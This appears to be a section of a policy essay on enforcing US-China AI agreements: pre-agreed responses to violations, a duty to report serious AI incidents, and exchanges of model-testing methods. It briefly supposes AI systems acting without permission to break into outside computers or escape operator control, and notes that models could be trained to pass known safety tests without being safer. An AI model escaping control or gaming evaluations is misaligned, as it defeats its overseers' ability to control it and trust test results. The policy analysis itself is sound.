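### Agreeing on the response in advance

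Fred Iklé warned that a democracy may find a violation and then fail to respond. Leaders can partly avoid this by deciding on a response in advance, while relations are still good.

The Iran nuclear deal had the best-known arrangement of this kind, called "snapback". Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the deal. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep sanctions relief, the old sanctions returned. Russia and China couldn't veto the sanctions' return, because the vote was on whether to continue the relief. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later.

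The right to use snapback was also limited in time. It expired in October 2025, which pushed the Europeans to act when they did. A country that leaves an agreement may lose its remedies as well as its duties. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because Washington had left the deal two years earlier.

No outside body would punish a breach of the AI pledges, but the two governments could agree on steps for handling a suspected one. One side would ask about a suspicious event, and the other would have a fixed number of days to answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the first side could suspend its own compliance. Congress could also decide in advance on further responses, such as funding new defences.

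Automatic penalties are dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous. It would be safer to impose them for a failure to answer, which nobody can dispute. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate with checks as a violation in itself.

Better detection reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating. In the earlier example, China gained 100 by cheating. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be 500 to deter it. With the 61 percent chance from two inspections, about 165 would be enough. A suspended pledge and some extra military spending might amount to a penalty of 165, but hardly one of 500.

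### A duty to warn of serious AI incidents

The published terms of the September deal create a channel for AI incidents but don't say that either side must use it. EconoTimes reports that Bessent thought either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but this would not require either side to send them.

A useful duty to report AI incidents would first define which incidents count. One possible threshold is any event in which an AI system, acting without permission, enters computers outside its developer's control or disrupts a weapon, a warning system or an essential public service. The duty would cover companies, universities and the armed forces. The government would send a first message within 24 hours of learning of the incident, giving the time, the kind of system, whether anyone had contained it, and a person to call. The message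 would not include the model or a technical account of how the system broke out.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a precedent. In 1986 a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow had announced the disaster. Five months later governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to warn others of a nuclear accident whose radiation may cross its borders. The convention lists what the warning must contain and covers reactors regardless of who operates them. It does not require countries to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. An AI agreement might well include the same exception for weapons.

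Many American incidents become public anyway, and this limits the loss if Americans report everything while China stays silent, as critics would predict. Suppose each country has ten serious incidents a year. The press reveals eight of the American ones, and three of the Chinese ones leave traces abroad.

| Situation | American incidents China knows about | Chinese incidents the US knows about |
|---|---|---|
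| No duty to warn | 8 | 3 |
| Only the US complies | 10 | 3 |
| Both comply | 10 | 10 |

If China cheats and sends no warnings, the United States learns no less than it would have without the pledge. It will have disclosed two incidents that would otherwise have stayed secret, but even those warnings might prevent China from mistaking an accident for an attack. If these numbers are roughly right, the United States risks two disclosures for a chance to learn about seven Chinese incidents.

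The three incidents that leave traces abroad would also help test whether China was keeping its promise. If American investigators had already found an incident and China did not report it, they would know China had broken it. China's best way to cheat would be to report the three incidents that foreigners could see and hide the other seven, so Washington should not treat a few prompt Chinese warnings as proof that China is reporting every incident.

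The United States might struggle to keep its side of the pledge. The federal government can't warn Beijing about something that a company hasn't told it, and California's 15-day reporting deadline is far longer than China's four-hour one. To give prompt warnings, Washington would first need a federal rule that requires faster reporting.

An emergency channel for AI also works only if both sides answer it. After American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. Operators on the line between Washington and Moscow exchange test messages every hour. Regular tests of the AI channel, with a named duty officer on each side, would show before an emergency whether it worked.

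If China concealed an incident, the United States should keep the channel open, because it would still need a way to explain its own accidents. It could respond by publishing what it knew and leaving technical details out of later warnings. The duty itself could expire after two years while the channel stayed open.

### An exchange of testing methods

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such tests might check whether a model can break into a computer network, escape its operator's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

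Unequal compliance here would mean that the Americans share their methods while the Chinese mostly listen. That is a realistic worry. Sheehan writes that research on the safety of the most advanced models is better established in the United States than in China, though the American lead may not last.

But the United States could benefit from an unequal exchange. If better tests lead a Chinese company to find and fix a dangerous flaw, Americans are safer too, because anyone can download most Chinese models. In the earlier test of whether a pledge is worth making, this adds to B, the benefit that doesn't depend on Chinese compliance.

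The main risk of sharing knowledge about testing is that some of it also helps developers build stronger models. Someone who knows how to get a model to reveal its hacking ability may learn how to improve that ability. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and would share a hypothetical technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can yet measure either effect that precisely. When a technique is too risky to share, Sheehan would have the experts discuss their general approach to testing instead.

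The exchange could start with methods that researchers have already published. Next, both sides could test the same openly available model and compare results, which would reveal differences in testing skill without exposing either country's best systems. Each country would keep its most sensitive material secret, such as the test questions about pathogens. Secrecy also protects the tests, because a company that knew the questions could train a model to pass without making it safer.

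Small, matched steps would limit the loss if one side held back. Each delegation would bring a method and a set of results to every meeting. If the Chinese brought nothing, the Americans would notice at once, so the chance of detecting a breach of this part of the promise is close to 1. The Americans could then postpone the next meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander add that both delegations must include technical experts as well as senior officials, to avoid repeating the mismatch at the 2024 talks in Geneva.

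It is harder to know whether Chinese companies use the methods afterwards. American testers can download an open Chinese model and run the same tests without asking permission or revealing anything to China. A poor result would suggest the developer had skipped the tests or ignored their results. This check does not work for models that China keeps closed, including any that its armed forces adapt in secret.

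The talks should also stay separate from chip controls. Sheehan would walk away if Beijing offered safety measures in return for chips, because a government that sees safety as a concession is unlikely to pursue it seriously. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators already kept export controls out of the incident proposal in September.

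### Whether the safeguards would sink the deal

A government that demands definitions, deadlines, inspections and penalties may seem to expect cheating or to be planning it. China has reason to be suspicious of such demands. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. They could see a long list of American checks as an attempt to protect an American advantage.

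MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a regular exchange of information in which neither side trades concessions. Limits on releasing models might come later, once gradual contact has restored "a minimum level of trust". They think that if the United States demands terms now, it could lose the modest cooperation already available.

Only some safeguards need China's consent. The United States can watch China more closely, publish a yearly report, protect whistleblowers and prepare for a breach without putting any of this in the agreement. Kennedy's four safeguards were public and plainly reflected distrust, but the Soviet Union still went ahead with the test ban. Shared definitions, a review date and an exit clause do need Chinese consent, but they bind both sides equally and reveal no military secrets. They also protect China against the next American president. If Beijing rejected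 even a common text, Washington would learn something it can't learn from the present pledges, which countries can join without giving anything up.

The objection is largely right about inspections, however. The dispute over them helped to prevent a ban on all nuclear tests in 1963, and neither army is likely to let the other study how it approves attacks. A strict rule that an officer must approve every target probably needs inspections, but the Lima pledge and the incident channel don't, because the United States gives up little by keeping its side of them. If neither side will accept inspections, negotiators would do better to narrow the rule, as they narrowed the test ban, than to sign the strict version and hope that China follows it.
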